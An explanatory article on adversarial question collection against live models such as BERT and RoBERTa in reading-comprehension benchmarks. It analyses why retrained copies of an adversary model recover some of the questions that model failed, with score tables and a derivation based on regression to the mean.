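# Benchmarks built from one model's failures, and why retrained copies of that model do better on them

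## How questions are collected against a live model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to mark a model's output. Most authors write the questions without a particular model in mind. In model-in-the-loop adversarial data collection, people write questions to defeat a trained model, which answers each one immediately, and they keep only the questions it gets wrong. This fixed model is the *adversary model*, and each question it gets wrong is a *retained question*. The adversary model therefore scores zero on the finished dataset, but copies of it retrained on the same training data get some of the questions right.

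### Models, tasks and scores

The adversary models in the best-known experiments date from before 2020. Two of them, Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa, are language models that engineers train in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of worked examples of one task. For example, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), fine-tuned BERT on about 23,100 question-answer pairs.

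The second stage, fine-tuning, is partly random. It adds a new output layer with random initial values, then trains the model on small batches of examples in shuffled order. A number called the random seed determines both the initial values and the order. A *retrained copy* of a model has the same architecture, pretrained starting point and training data, but a different seed. It usually reaches a similar overall score but disagrees with the first model on some questions.

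Much of the work on this method concerns reading comprehension. For *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, ask up to five questions about each paragraph, and highlight the answers in the text. The dataset holds 107,785 questions. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and a worker asked what causes precipitation to fall and highlighted "gravity". Because every answer is text copied from the passage, a program can grade answers automatically.

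Rajpurkar and colleagues used two measures, and later work has kept both. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of the model's answers that are identical to a reference answer, once the program has dropped punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for partial overlap. Let P be the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and R the share of the words in the reference answer that also occur in the model's. Then

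F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

multiplied by 100 and averaged over all questions. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Both of the model's words occur in the reference answer, so P is 1. Two of the reference answer's four words (leaving out "the") occur in the model's, so R is 1/2. F1 comes to 67, while exact match gives nothing. People disagree in just this way: when Rajpurkar and colleagues marked one worker's answers against the others', people scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1, mostly because they drew the edges of an answer differently.

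The other task is natural language inference, in which the model reads a context and a second statement, the hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) told their workers that a hypothesis is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral). One of their contexts is a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left as the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The correct label is entailment, but the adversary model labeled it neutral. There is no partial credit, and with three equally common labels, random guessing would score 33%, the chance level.

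### Saturated tests and surface cues

By 2018, ordinary test sets were quickly becoming too easy for models. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 on SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score, by then put at 91.22, in September 2018. Models took ten months to pass the human score on a harder version with more than 50,000 unanswerable questions mixed in. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall that GLUE, a bundle of language tasks its makers had thought out of reach of existing methods, saturated within a year. The same models still failed on simple challenge examples, so Kiela and colleagues did not conclude that models could read.

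One explanation was surface cues, patterns in a dataset that let a program find the right answer without understanding the text. In SQuAD, a program can answer many questions by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then returning a name if the question begins with "who" or a date if it begins with "when". In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) checked 100 SQuAD questions by hand and found that the passage stated the answer outright for 57% of them.

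A live adversary can screen out such questions without anyone having to identify the cue. If the model answers by matching words, questions that word matching can answer never enter the dataset. This seems to happen in practice. In the first of the three datasets that Bartolo and colleagues built, the share of questions with an explicitly stated answer fell to 8%. However, the method can only remove cues that the adversary model exploits, and a model may fail a question for reasons that have little to do with reading.

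### Early versions of the method

Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), who introduced *MCTest*, a set of short children's stories with multiple-choice questions, briefly suggested, as future work, running existing techniques automatically while authors were writing, to show whether a machine answered a question too easily. The questions would then get harder as the machines improved.

Four years later Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, ran a contest called Build It Break It, The Language Edition. "Builders" made systems for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. "Breakers" looked at the systems' outputs for one batch of sentences, then wrote pairs of test sentences that differed in one respect, such as "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!". A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and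 the other wrong. But the breakers learned whether a pair had succeeded only after the builders had run their systems on it.

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) built *DROP* by testing questions against a live model as workers wrote them. Workers could submit only questions that the model, a reading-comprehension system called BiDAF, failed to solve. The 96,567 questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. For example, one passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million. When asked how much more the painting sold for than the estimate, BiDAF answered "$16.3 million". BiDAF was no longer among the best models by then, but Dua and colleagues chose it because it was the easiest to run on a server.

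*Quoref* (2019) did the same with a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD. Its questions are meant to require coreference resolution, which means working out which person or thing a pronoun or description refers to. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) presents evidence that, despite the adversary, many Quoref questions can still be answered from surface cues, so a high score may not reflect skill at coreference.

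Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI over several rounds. They gave each worker a context and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that the model would mislabel. The worker saw the probability the model gave to each label and had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model's label differed from the target, other people checked the example. In the first round, the model's label differed on 29.68% of examples, but the checkers confirmed the worker's label on only 18.33% of all examples, so more than a third of the model's apparent errors were not confirmed.

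### The Beat the AI protocol

The fullest account of the method in reading comprehension comes from Bartolo and colleagues, then all at University College London. DROP had required certain types of answer, and Quoref had covered only coreference, a known weak spot. Bartolo's group instead let annotators try to fool each model on the task it was trained for, by writing SQuAD-style questions about SQuAD passages for models trained on SQuAD.

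1. The annotator reads a passage, writes a question about it and highlights the answer.
2. The adversary model receives the passage and the question, but not the highlighted answer, and returns a stretch of the passage.
3. A program computes the F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins, and the annotator changes the question or writes a new one and goes back to step 2.
4. If it is 40% or lower, the annotator wins, and the question enters the dataset with the annotator's answer as its key.
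5. For the questions set aside for validation and testing, at least three other people read the passage and highlight an answer of their own. The question stays if at least one of them agrees with the original annotator.

Two identical answers have an F1 of 100, so step 3 rejects every question that the adversary model answers exactly. The model's exact match on the retained questions must therefore be zero. Its F1 can be slightly higher, because an answer with up to 40% overlap still counts as a loss for the model.

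The annotators were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $2.00 for a task of up to five winning questions. Of the 1,386 who completed the training exercise, 752 qualified. The researchers then read a sample of each worker's output and discarded everything written by the 99 workers for whom fewer than 80% of the sampled tasks passed.

Bartolo and colleagues ran the whole process once with each of three adversary models. BiDAF, the oldest, is a network that predates large pretrained language models. BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large are the bigger versions of the two models described above. Each run produced 12,000 questions: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

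| Adversary model | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts won by annotators | Mean time per task | Questions other people could answer | Other people's F1 on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 87.95% | 78.5 |
| BERT-Large | 90.3 | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 85.41% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 93.6 | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 82.63% | 73.7 |

Annotators beat stronger models less often, but their success rate fell by only about three percentage points from BERT to RoBERTa, and the tasks against RoBERTa took slightly less time. Annotators still beat RoBERTa on 44% of attempts, although it scored above the usual human figure on SQuAD.

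The last two columns are harder to interpret. Other people also had more trouble with questions that a stronger model got wrong, which could mean the questions were more demanding or that more of them were faulty. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are hard to separate, and that their answerability check inevitably discards some valid questions. The check is also lenient, since a question passes even if two of the three checkers disagree with the answer key.

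NLP-progress' *Question answering* page includes an example from the BiDAF dataset. The passage recounts Martin Luther's marriage to Katharina von Bora and quotes what he wrote about it to Wenceslaus Link: "the Lord has plunged me into marriage". The question is "In a letter who did Luther credit for his union with Katharina?", and the answer is "the Lord". The passage doesn't contain the words "letter", "credit" or "union". A model that looked for a person's name near the mention of writing would probably answer "Link".

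Other retained questions test odder skills. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Dynabench.QA*, which describes the same data, includes a passage listing classes of organic compounds with their abbreviations. One annotator asked which class has a number in its abbreviation. The answer is amides, written R-C(O)-NR2, and a reader can find it by looking for a digit, with no knowledge of chemistry and hardly any reading.

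### What the 40% threshold gets wrong

Whether a question enters the dataset depends on how many words the model's answer shares with the annotator's, as measured by F1 score. After early trials, Bartolo and colleagues set the threshold at 40%, so that a model would not be marked wrong for answering "New York City" where the annotator had highlighted "New York", a pair with an F1 of 80%. Kaushik and colleagues later adopted the same threshold.

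When one answer contains the whole of the other, the result depends only on their lengths. If the shorter answer has k words and the longer one n, F1 is 2k/(k + n), which exceeds 40% only when k is more than a quarter of n. A one-word answer from the model therefore fails whenever the annotator highlighted a span of four or more words containing it, even if that one word fully answers the question. Conversely, a wrong answer passes if it repeats enough of the right one.

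Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, documented the second kind of error from their own work as annotators. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. For a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection, they wrote 100 questions against a fixed question-answering model on Dynabench, the web platform that Kiela and colleagues built for this kind of work. The platform credited them with beating the model 47 times, but they attributed two of those to their own highlighting mistakes. In another 10 cases, the model was wrong and the platform counted its answer as right. The overlap rule therefore missed 10 of the model's 55 genuine failures, or 18%.

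One of the missed failures was on a question about what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The annotators' answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film. SQuAD's F1 formula gives the model's answer a score of 80. Another missed failure was on a question about when a walkway was open to pedestrians only. The model answered "5:00 am to 3:30 pm", but the annotators' answer was "5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST". The two answers share four words, which gives an F1 of 53 even though the model's closing time is hours too early.

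Dua and colleagues had already partly fixed this problem when they scored models on DROP. They set F1 to zero if the numbers in the two answers differed, regardless of the other words. This rule would have caught the walkway example but not the sequel example. Romero Diaz and colleagues suggested training a language model to replace or supplement the word count.

The two errors do unequal damage, because missing a failure leaves out a question that belonged in the dataset, while counting a correct short answer as a failure adds a question that the adversary model had in effect answered. One hundred questions from three specialists are too few to show how common either error is among crowdworkers, and the specialists thought the rule might suit crowdsourced answers better than their own.

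The threshold also changed what people wrote. The model tended to give the shortest answer it could, so Romero Diaz and colleagues began asking questions that needed a long one, such as the "full location" of a TV show's plot. Many of their successful questions were unnatural, including one that begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". An annotator working alone needed about 26 minutes for each success.

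### Live collection and filtering afterwards

Bartolo and colleagues distinguish live collection from *adversarial filtering*, in which people or programs first produce the questions with no model answering them. The builders then run an adversary model over the whole pool and remove the questions it gets right. A simple example is the Challenge Set of ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. According to NLP-progress, it contains only questions that two basic algorithms, one based on text retrieval and the other on word co-occurrence, both got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a much later benchmark of expert questions, also involved screening against large language models.

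Filtering can only select from questions that already exist. An annotator working against a live model sees each failure and near miss, forms a view of what the model is bad at, and writes the next question accordingly. This can expose weaknesses that an existing pool might rarely or never test, but the questions can also cluster around that one model's habits.

An experiment by Kaushik and colleagues gives some idea of how much each part contributes. They randomly assigned workers to write questions against a live BERT model, against a live ELECTRA model, or with no model. Everyone wrote five questions per passage for the same base pay, and those writing against a model earned a $0.15 bonus for each question that fooled it. The researchers then took the passages with at least one question that had fooled BERT, and measured the same BERT model's exact match on equal numbers of questions from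 different sources. BERT scored 32.5 on questions by workers who had no model, 29.6 on a random sample of the questions written to fool it, and 0.0 on the questions that had fooled it.

Trying to fool BERT thus lowered its score by about three points, and keeping only the questions it failed lowered it by another thirty. The three-point figure may be an overestimate, because the comparison leaves out every passage for which BERT answered all five of the workers' questions correctly. But these workers could move on after a failed attempt. The annotators in Beat the AI had to keep rewriting each question until the model got it wrong, so live feedback may account for more of the drop there.

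## What happened when the adversary models were retrained

An adversary model scores zero on its own retained questions because only those it answered wrongly were kept, but a second model of the same kind might not. Bartolo and colleagues tested this on all three of their datasets. They retrained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa ten times each, changing only the random seed, and scored every copy on the questions the original had answered wrongly.

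| Model | Question set | Original EM | Copies' mean EM (standard deviation) | Original F1 | Copies' mean F1 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | Validation | 0.0 | 10.7 (0.8) | 5.3 | 20.4 (1.0) |
| BiDAF | Test | 0.0 | 11.6 (1.0) | 5.5 | 21.3 (1.2) |
| BERT-Large | Validation | 0.0 | 19.7 (1.0) | 4.9 | 30.1 (1.2) |
| BERT-Large | Test | 0.0 | 18.9 (1.2) | 5.3 | 29.4 (1.1) |
| RoBERTa-Large | Validation | 0.0 | 15.7 (0.9) | 6.1 | 25.8 (1.2) |
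| RoBERTa-Large | Test | 0.0 | 16.1 (0.8) | 5.9 | 26.7 (0.9) |

Each set has 1,000 questions, so the retrained BERT copies gave the exact answer to an average of 189 test questions that the original BERT had got wrong. The original's SQuAD scores were in line with those other researchers had reported for the same architecture, so it was not an unusually poor run.

Even a weaker BERT beat the original on these questions. Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT on only 10,000 SQuAD questions, about a ninth of the full training set. This model scored about five points lower than the original in exact match (EM) on SQuAD itself, but it scored 15.6 EM on the test questions, where the original scores zero. The original's zero is therefore a poor measure of what BERT can do.

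BiDAF's retrained copies recovered the fewest questions, which is a little surprising. BiDAF doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so the random seed determines far more of its starting point than it does for BERT or RoBERTa, and one might expect its copies to differ most from the original. Perhaps many of the questions that beat BiDAF were too hard for any BiDAF trained on SQuAD.

### Why the originals have an F1 of about 5

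The original models have small F1 scores because some of their answers were partly correct but fell below the 40% threshold. For example, a model that returned one word of a five-word answer scores 33 points of F1 on that question, but it was still counted as beaten by the annotator.

The original model can score no more than 40 points on any retained question. BERT averaged 5.3 on the test set, so its answer must have shared at least one word with the answer key on at least 13% of the questions (5.3 divided by 40). On most of the rest, it probably pointed to the wrong part of the passage.

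The threshold doesn't limit the copies. The BERT copies get 18.9 of their 29.4 F1 points on the test set from exact answers, which earn 100 points each. The other 10.5 points come from partly correct answers among the remaining 81% of questions, which average about 13 points each. So the copies also came closer than the original on questions they didn't answer exactly.

Some of those partial answers probably had an F1 above 40%. If one of these copies had been the adversary, the collection rule would have rejected those questions too. Based on the published averages, a typical BERT copy would have kept between 19% and 45% of the test questions out of the dataset.

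### A fifth recovered, four fifths still wrong

The retrained copies answered up to a fifth of the questions correctly, which shows that BERT models can answer some of the questions the adversary failed. But they did far worse than BERT normally does on ordinary SQuAD questions, where the adversary scored 82.7 EM.

That 82.7 is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because SQuAD's usual marking accepts any of several reference answers, while the adversarial datasets have one answer per question. When Bartolo and colleagues reduced SQuAD to one answer per question by majority vote, retrained BERT models scored 74.8 EM, RoBERTa 73.2 and BiDAF 56.7. All three architectures thus kept between a fifth and a quarter of their SQuAD score on the questions that an earlier copy had answered incorrectly.

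People scored 63.9 EM on the test questions collected against BERT, so 100 is not a realistic ceiling. The researchers got this figure by marking one randomly chosen human checker's answer to each question against the answer key. The BERT copies reached about 30% of the human score.

So the retained questions are much harder than SQuAD for BERT models generally, not only for the one in the loop, which supports using the dataset as a hard test for new models. But they are easier than the original model's score of zero suggests, and anyone using the dataset to describe what BERT cannot do has to account for that.

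### Equal totals do not mean equal answers

The ten copies of each model scored within a narrow range. For BERT on the test set, the standard deviation was 1.2 points, or 12 questions out of 1,000. Each BERT copy got roughly 189 questions right, but similar totals don't mean that the copies got the same questions right.

Suppose that every question were a lottery, and each copy had an independent 18.9% chance of answering it. The number of correct answers would then vary between copies with a standard deviation of

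√(1000 × 0.189 × 0.811) ≈ 12 questions,

the same spread as in the experiment. Any two copies would have only about 36 correct answers in common, and at least one of the ten copies would answer 88% of the questions.

Suppose instead that the copies differ only on 24 similar questions, with half of the copies getting all 24 right and the other half getting all 24 wrong. If every copy also answers 177 other questions correctly, the average is again 189 and the standard deviation is again 12. But in this case, there would be about 800 questions out of the 1,000 that no copy gets right.

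Under the first assumption, nearly every retained question is in the dataset partly because of chance in one training run. Under the second, BERT trained on SQuAD can't answer most of the dataset. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but finding out where would require each copy's answers, and Bartolo and colleagues published means and standard deviations instead.

### How much adversarial training adds

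Researchers collect adversarial questions partly to train better models. To test whether this works, they can train a model on questions its predecessor got wrong, then measure its accuracy on new questions of the same kind. If the predecessor scored zero on those, almost any score will look like an improvement.

Retraining gives a better starting point. Bartolo and colleagues pointed out that a model can cover this much of the range just by being retrained on the old data. The F1 scores below are for each model on the test questions collected against it.

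| Model | Original | Retrained on SQuAD | Trained on its own 10,000 adversarial questions | Trained on SQuAD and those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 5.5 | 21.3 | 11.6 | 24.4 |
| BERT-Large | 5.3 | 29.4 | 47.9 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 5.9 | 26.7 | 41.0 | 45.9 |

BERT trained on the adversarial questions alone scored 42.6 points higher than the original BERT. Retraining on SQuAD would have produced 24.1 points of that gain, more than half, which leaves 18.5. For RoBERTa, the remaining gain is 14.3 points. Both remaining gains are still large, and many times the spread between runs.

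Adversarial training appears to help or hurt BiDAF depending on the baseline. It raised F1 from the original model's 5.5 to 11.6, but copies that had never seen an adversarial question scored 21.3. Part of that gap comes from the smaller training set, since BiDAF scored 15.7 when trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions. That is still higher than the 11.6 it reached with 10,000 adversarial ones.

Bartolo and colleagues also ran this equal-sized comparison on the other two models, taking the 10,000 SQuAD questions from the same passages as the adversarial ones. BERT scored 20.6 points higher when trained on the adversarial questions than on the SQuAD ones, and RoBERTa scored 18.9 points higher, so neither more data nor easier passages explains the advantage.

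The improvement doesn't seem to come from correcting one model's particular mistakes, either. BERT scored about the same on the test questions collected against BERT whether it had trained on questions collected against BiDAF (48.8) or against BERT (47.9), which suggests that what it learned was common to both training sets.

The paper's abstract leaves out the retraining baseline. It reports that RoBERTa, after training on the questions collected against BiDAF, reached 39.9 F1 on "questions that it cannot answer when trained on SQuAD". Only the RoBERTa used to collect those questions was unable to answer them. Retrained copies that saw only SQuAD reached 26.7 F1, so the gain is about 13 points rather than the 34 a reader would calculate from the original model's score.

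### An unexplained difference in the BERT scores

The BERT baseline is uncertain. Bartolo and colleagues twice report scores for models trained only on SQuAD, first in the retraining experiment and again in a comparison of training data mixtures. Both sets of scores are averages over ten runs on the same test questions. They match for BiDAF and RoBERTa, apart from a rounding-sized difference in one standard deviation. But BERT scores 18.9 EM and 29.4 F1 in the retraining experiment, and 24.4 EM and 35.9 F1 in the comparison.

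The two averages differ by 5.5 points. Chance can hardly explain that, since each average should be accurate to about 0.4 points, given a standard deviation of 1.2 over ten runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. BERT's training settings may have changed between the two experiments, or there may be a reporting error.

The size of the training gain depends on the baseline. Training BERT on SQuAD plus the adversarial questions raised its score to 54.1 F1, which is 24.7 points above the first baseline and 18.2 above the second. The second is probably the fairer comparison, since both scores come from the same experiment. Using it would also mean that BERT copies recover nearly a quarter of the questions rather than a fifth.

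### A second study, with a stricter control

Kaushik and colleagues worked on a larger scale, spending about $50,000 over seven months and collecting more than 150,000 question-answer pairs on 10,000 passages. RoBERTa, trained on the same examples as their adversary model, BERT, scored 7.3 EM on the questions that had fooled BERT.

This is a looser test than retraining, because RoBERTa's pretraining differs from BERT's and the 7.3 has no measure of spread between runs. Still, the result agrees in direction with the retraining results. RoBERTa scored 28.6 on a random sample of everything the workers had written to fool BERT, so keeping only BERT's failures removed about three quarters of RoBERTa's correct answers along with all of BERT's.

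The preprint reports 8.4 EM for a BERT trained on about half of the original examples, which looks closer to a retrained copy. However, the row for ELECTRA, a third model, has the same six scores as BERT's row. Two different models would not match on six averages, so at least one row must be wrong, and the 8.4 is unreliable. The same duplication affects BERT's scores of 29.6 EM on the random sample and 32.5 EM on questions written without a model. RoBERTa's scores on those two sets, 28.6 and 32.7, are very close to BERT's, so the comparison between the sets probably holds.

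The study's control for adversarial training is its more valuable contribution. Because workers were randomly assigned, Kaushik and colleagues could train on equal numbers of questions from the same pool of people and change only whether those people had written against a model. The scores below measure exact match on questions that had fooled the original BERT.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
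|---|---|---|
| Original 23,100 examples | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| 11,330 new questions written without a model | 33.6 | 42.9 |
| 11,330 new questions that had fooled BERT | 34.4 | 49.2 |
| Original examples plus the questions written without a model | 33.4 | 41.5 |
| Original examples plus the questions that had fooled BERT | 39.9 | 49.5 |

BERT's score rose from 0.0 to 34.4 after training on adversarial questions, the ones it had previously got wrong, and to 33.6 after training on ordinary questions instead. In the other three comparisons, training on adversarial questions raised scores by 6 to 8 points more than training on ordinary ones, which is a real advantage but a small part of the total rise.

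The new questions seem to have helped mainly because they resembled the test questions in ways unrelated to BERT's failures. The same workers wrote both sets, following similar instructions. RoBERTa's score on the workers' ordinary questions rose from 32.7 to 74.4 after it trained on others like them, so the original examples had evidently prepared it poorly for anything these workers wrote.

This casts some doubt on the gains of about 20 points in Beat the AI, where the control questions came from SQuAD and so had different authors who followed different instructions. Some of the apparent benefit of adversarial data may come from training on questions by the same annotators who wrote the test set. It is hard to say how much, because the Beat the AI annotators used SQuAD passages and a protocol based on SQuAD's, so the mismatch was probably smaller than in the later study.

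Training on the adversarial questions did help somewhat on a dataset collected by other people. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on the validation questions that Bartolo's group had collected to fool BERT. Their BERT scored 20.4 EM after training on the original examples plus the questions that had fooled it, compared with 15.3 when the added questions were ordinary ones.

The order reversed on less adversarial material. On all twelve of the other question-answering datasets tested, BERT trained only on questions that had fooled it did worse than BERT trained only on ordinary ones. On SQuAD, for example, it scored 42.6 EM, compared with 56.4. RoBERTa mostly followed the same pattern, with a clear exception on DROP, whose questions were also written against a live model.

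Training on the adversarial questions also made the outcome depend more on the random seed. BERT scored 34.4 after this training, with a spread of 5.1 points between runs, compared with 33.6 and a spread of 0.3 after training on ordinary questions. A team that trained each version once could easily have found the adversarial data five points ahead or behind.

### Attacking the new model instead

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a follow-up to Beat the AI, measured improvement by having crowdworkers try to fool a model trained to be harder to fool. Counting only errors that passed validation, they fooled it on 8.8% of attempts on average, compared with 17.6% for the best of the comparison models.

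No model starts with an automatic zero in this kind of test, because each one faces new questions and the researchers count its successes as well as its failures. Retraining alone therefore can't explain the halved error rate, though it can explain a rise from zero on an old dataset. But the test needs new human work for every model, and it is fair only if the people attacking each model are equally skilled and try equally hard.

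## The probability of failing again

Suppose annotators write 300 questions for an adversary model. Every copy of the model can answer 100 of them, no copy can answer another 100, and any one copy has an even chance on each of the last 100. The adversary model is one of these copies, so it fails the 100 impossible questions and about 50 of the even-chance ones. Those roughly 150 questions become the benchmark, and the adversary model scores zero on it. A retrained copy also fails the 100 impossible questions, but it answers about half of the other 50, so it scores about 25 out of 150, or 17%.

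The copy is no better than the original. It also fails about 25 of the 150 questions that the original answered correctly, but the annotators left those out of the benchmark. On the full 300, both models get about 150 right.

### The expected score of a retrained copy

The same reasoning works for any mixture of questions. Let p(x) be the share of retrained copies that answer question x correctly, counting every copy the training procedure could produce. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this share for image labeling by training 60,000 small networks that differed only in their random seed. For one test image, 36.2% of the networks gave the right label, so p(x) is about 0.362.

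Let E[...] stand for the average over all the questions that annotators attempted, and let μ = E[p] be the average success rate of a copy on those questions. Then:

1. The original fails question x with probability 1 − p(x), so the share of attempts that become retained questions is E[1 − p], or 1 − μ.
2. A fresh copy answers x correctly with probability p(x). Its seed has no connection with the original's, so the probability that the original fails x and the copy answers it is p(x)(1 − p(x)).
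3. The copy's expected score on the retained questions is the average of the second quantity divided by the first:

score = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p].

The numerator equals μ − E[p²]. The variance of p, which measures how much questions differ in difficulty, is Var(p) = E[p²] − μ². The numerator is therefore μ(1 − μ) − Var(p).

It helps to rewrite this in terms of how closely two copies' results match. Give each copy a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. Two copies both get a 1 with probability E[p²], so the covariance of their results is E[p²] − μ², which is again Var(p). Each copy's own results have variance μ(1 − μ). The correlation between the two copies is therefore

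ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ)).

Substituting this into the numerator gives μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), and dividing by 1 − μ leaves

score = μ(1 − ρ).

In the example with 300 questions, μ is 1/2 and ρ is 2/3, so the score is 1/6, or 17%, as before.

If ρ = 1, all copies answer the same questions correctly and fail the same ones, so a fresh copy scores zero, as the original did. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar case in a data pipeline. Two supposedly separate checks of a satellite catalogue imported the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code, even a wrong one.

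If ρ = 0, every question has the same p(x), and chance alone determined which ones the original failed. The retained questions are then a random sample of the attempts, and a fresh copy has an expected score of μ on them, the same as on everything else. Since a variance can't be negative, ρ can't be negative here, so a copy's expected score must lie between zero and μ.

Software engineers developed a similar model earlier for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on each output. This works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a function they called the "intensity of coincident errors" to describe the tendency of versions to fail together, and it corresponds to 1 − p(x) in the notation above. When inputs differ in difficulty, the probability that two versions both fail is (1 − μ)² + Var(p),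 which is higher than the (1 − μ)² predicted by independence.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 test of whether separately written programs fail independently, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The agents worked separately but from the same specification, and many of the shared failures came from its difficult or ambiguous parts.

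### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result that depends partly on chance, the same cases tend to be less extreme the next time. A question enters the benchmark because it is hard for this kind of model, because chance in the original model's training led it to fail that question, or both. The question is just as hard for a retrained copy, but chance affects each training run differently, so the copy tends to answer some of the questions that the original failed.

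Picking lucky models works the same way as picking unlucky questions. Jordan split the photographs in the test set into two halves and looked for networks that did unusually well on the first half. Of the 60,000 networks, the one that did best on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points.

Conversely, if annotators had kept only the questions the original got right, a retrained copy would have appeared worse than the original.

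### An estimate for Beat the AI

Bartolo and colleagues published enough data to estimate ρ for their three adversary models, though they didn't do so. Annotators beat BERT on 47.1% of attempts, so μ is about 0.529. Setting 0.529(1 − ρ) equal to the copies' exact-match score of 0.189 gives ρ of about 0.64.

| Model | Estimated μ | Copies' score on retained questions | Estimated ρ | Share of discarded questions a copy would fail |
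|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.41 | 11.6% | 0.71 | 17% |
| BERT-Large | 0.53 | 18.9% | 0.64 | 17% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.56 | 16.1% | 0.71 | 13% |

BiDAF's copies had the lowest score because BiDAF answers fewer questions correctly overall, so a copy also gets fewer of the original's failures right. By this estimate, BiDAF's copies were no more alike than RoBERTa's.

The last column gives the reverse of the retraining result, the chance that a copy fails a question the original answered. This chance is E[p(1 − p)] / E[p], which equals (1 − μ)(1 − ρ). For BERT, out of every 1,000 attempts, the original answers 529 and fails 471. A copy fails 89 of the 529 and answers 89 of the 471, so it also answers 529 in total. The benchmark contains only the questions the original failed, so it shows only the copy's gains.

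These estimates are rough. The win rate depends on the 40% F1 threshold, while the copies' score counts only exact matches. By that threshold, a copy might have won on anything from 19% to 45% of the retained questions. At 45%, ρ would be only about 0.15, but nearly all of the copies' partial credit would have to come from answers just over the threshold. The paper's other figure for BERT's exact match on these questions, 24.4, would give ρ of about 0.54.

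Validation pushes the estimate in the other direction. The researchers later removed about 15% of the questions collected against BERT because no checker agreed with the answer key, but the 47.1% includes those questions. A copy would presumably have failed most of them too. If it had failed them all, it would have scored about 16% on the full set of questions the original failed, and ρ would be about 0.70.

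The most serious problem is that the formula treats the original as another copy. That is correct when someone filters an existing pool of questions, because the questions don't depend on the original's seed. But the Beat the AI annotators tailored their questions to the original's mistakes, not the copies', so the copies would probably have answered more than 52.9% of the attempts. If they had answered 60%, for example, they would have failed only about 3% of the discarded questions, not 17%. Checking this directly would require the copies' answers to the discarded questions.

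### Questions that several copies all fail

A question that has beaten several copies is less likely to be there by chance. Suppose the annotators keep only questions that K copies have all failed. Question x now survives with probability (1 − p(x))^K, so a fresh copy's expected score is

E[p(1 − p)^K] / E[(1 − p)^K].

To calculate this, one needs to know how p(x) is distributed, not just its mean and variance. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). Keeping only questions that K copies failed multiplies the density by (1 − p)^K, which gives another Beta distribution with b + K in place of b. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so a fresh copy's expected score is

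a / (a + b + K).

The parameters a and b follow from the earlier estimates of μ and ρ, because μ = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For BERT, a is about 0.30 and b is about 0.26. When both are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most questions close to p = 0 or p = 1.

The choice of curve matters because many distributions share BERT's μ and ρ. In one alternative, all copies answer 35% of the attempted questions correctly, no copy answers another 29% correctly, and each copy has an even chance on the remaining 36%. In another, all copies answer 42% correctly, and each copy has an 18.9% chance on every other question. The chosen curve and these two alternatives give the same score after one failure but very different scores after ten.

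| Copies that all failed | Questions left from 1,000 attempts (Beta) | Fresh copy's score (Beta) | Fresh copy's score (always, never or even chance) | Fresh copy's score (always or 18.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 471 | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 2 | 382 | 11.5% | 11.6% | 18.9% |
| 5 | 290 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 236 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 18.9% |

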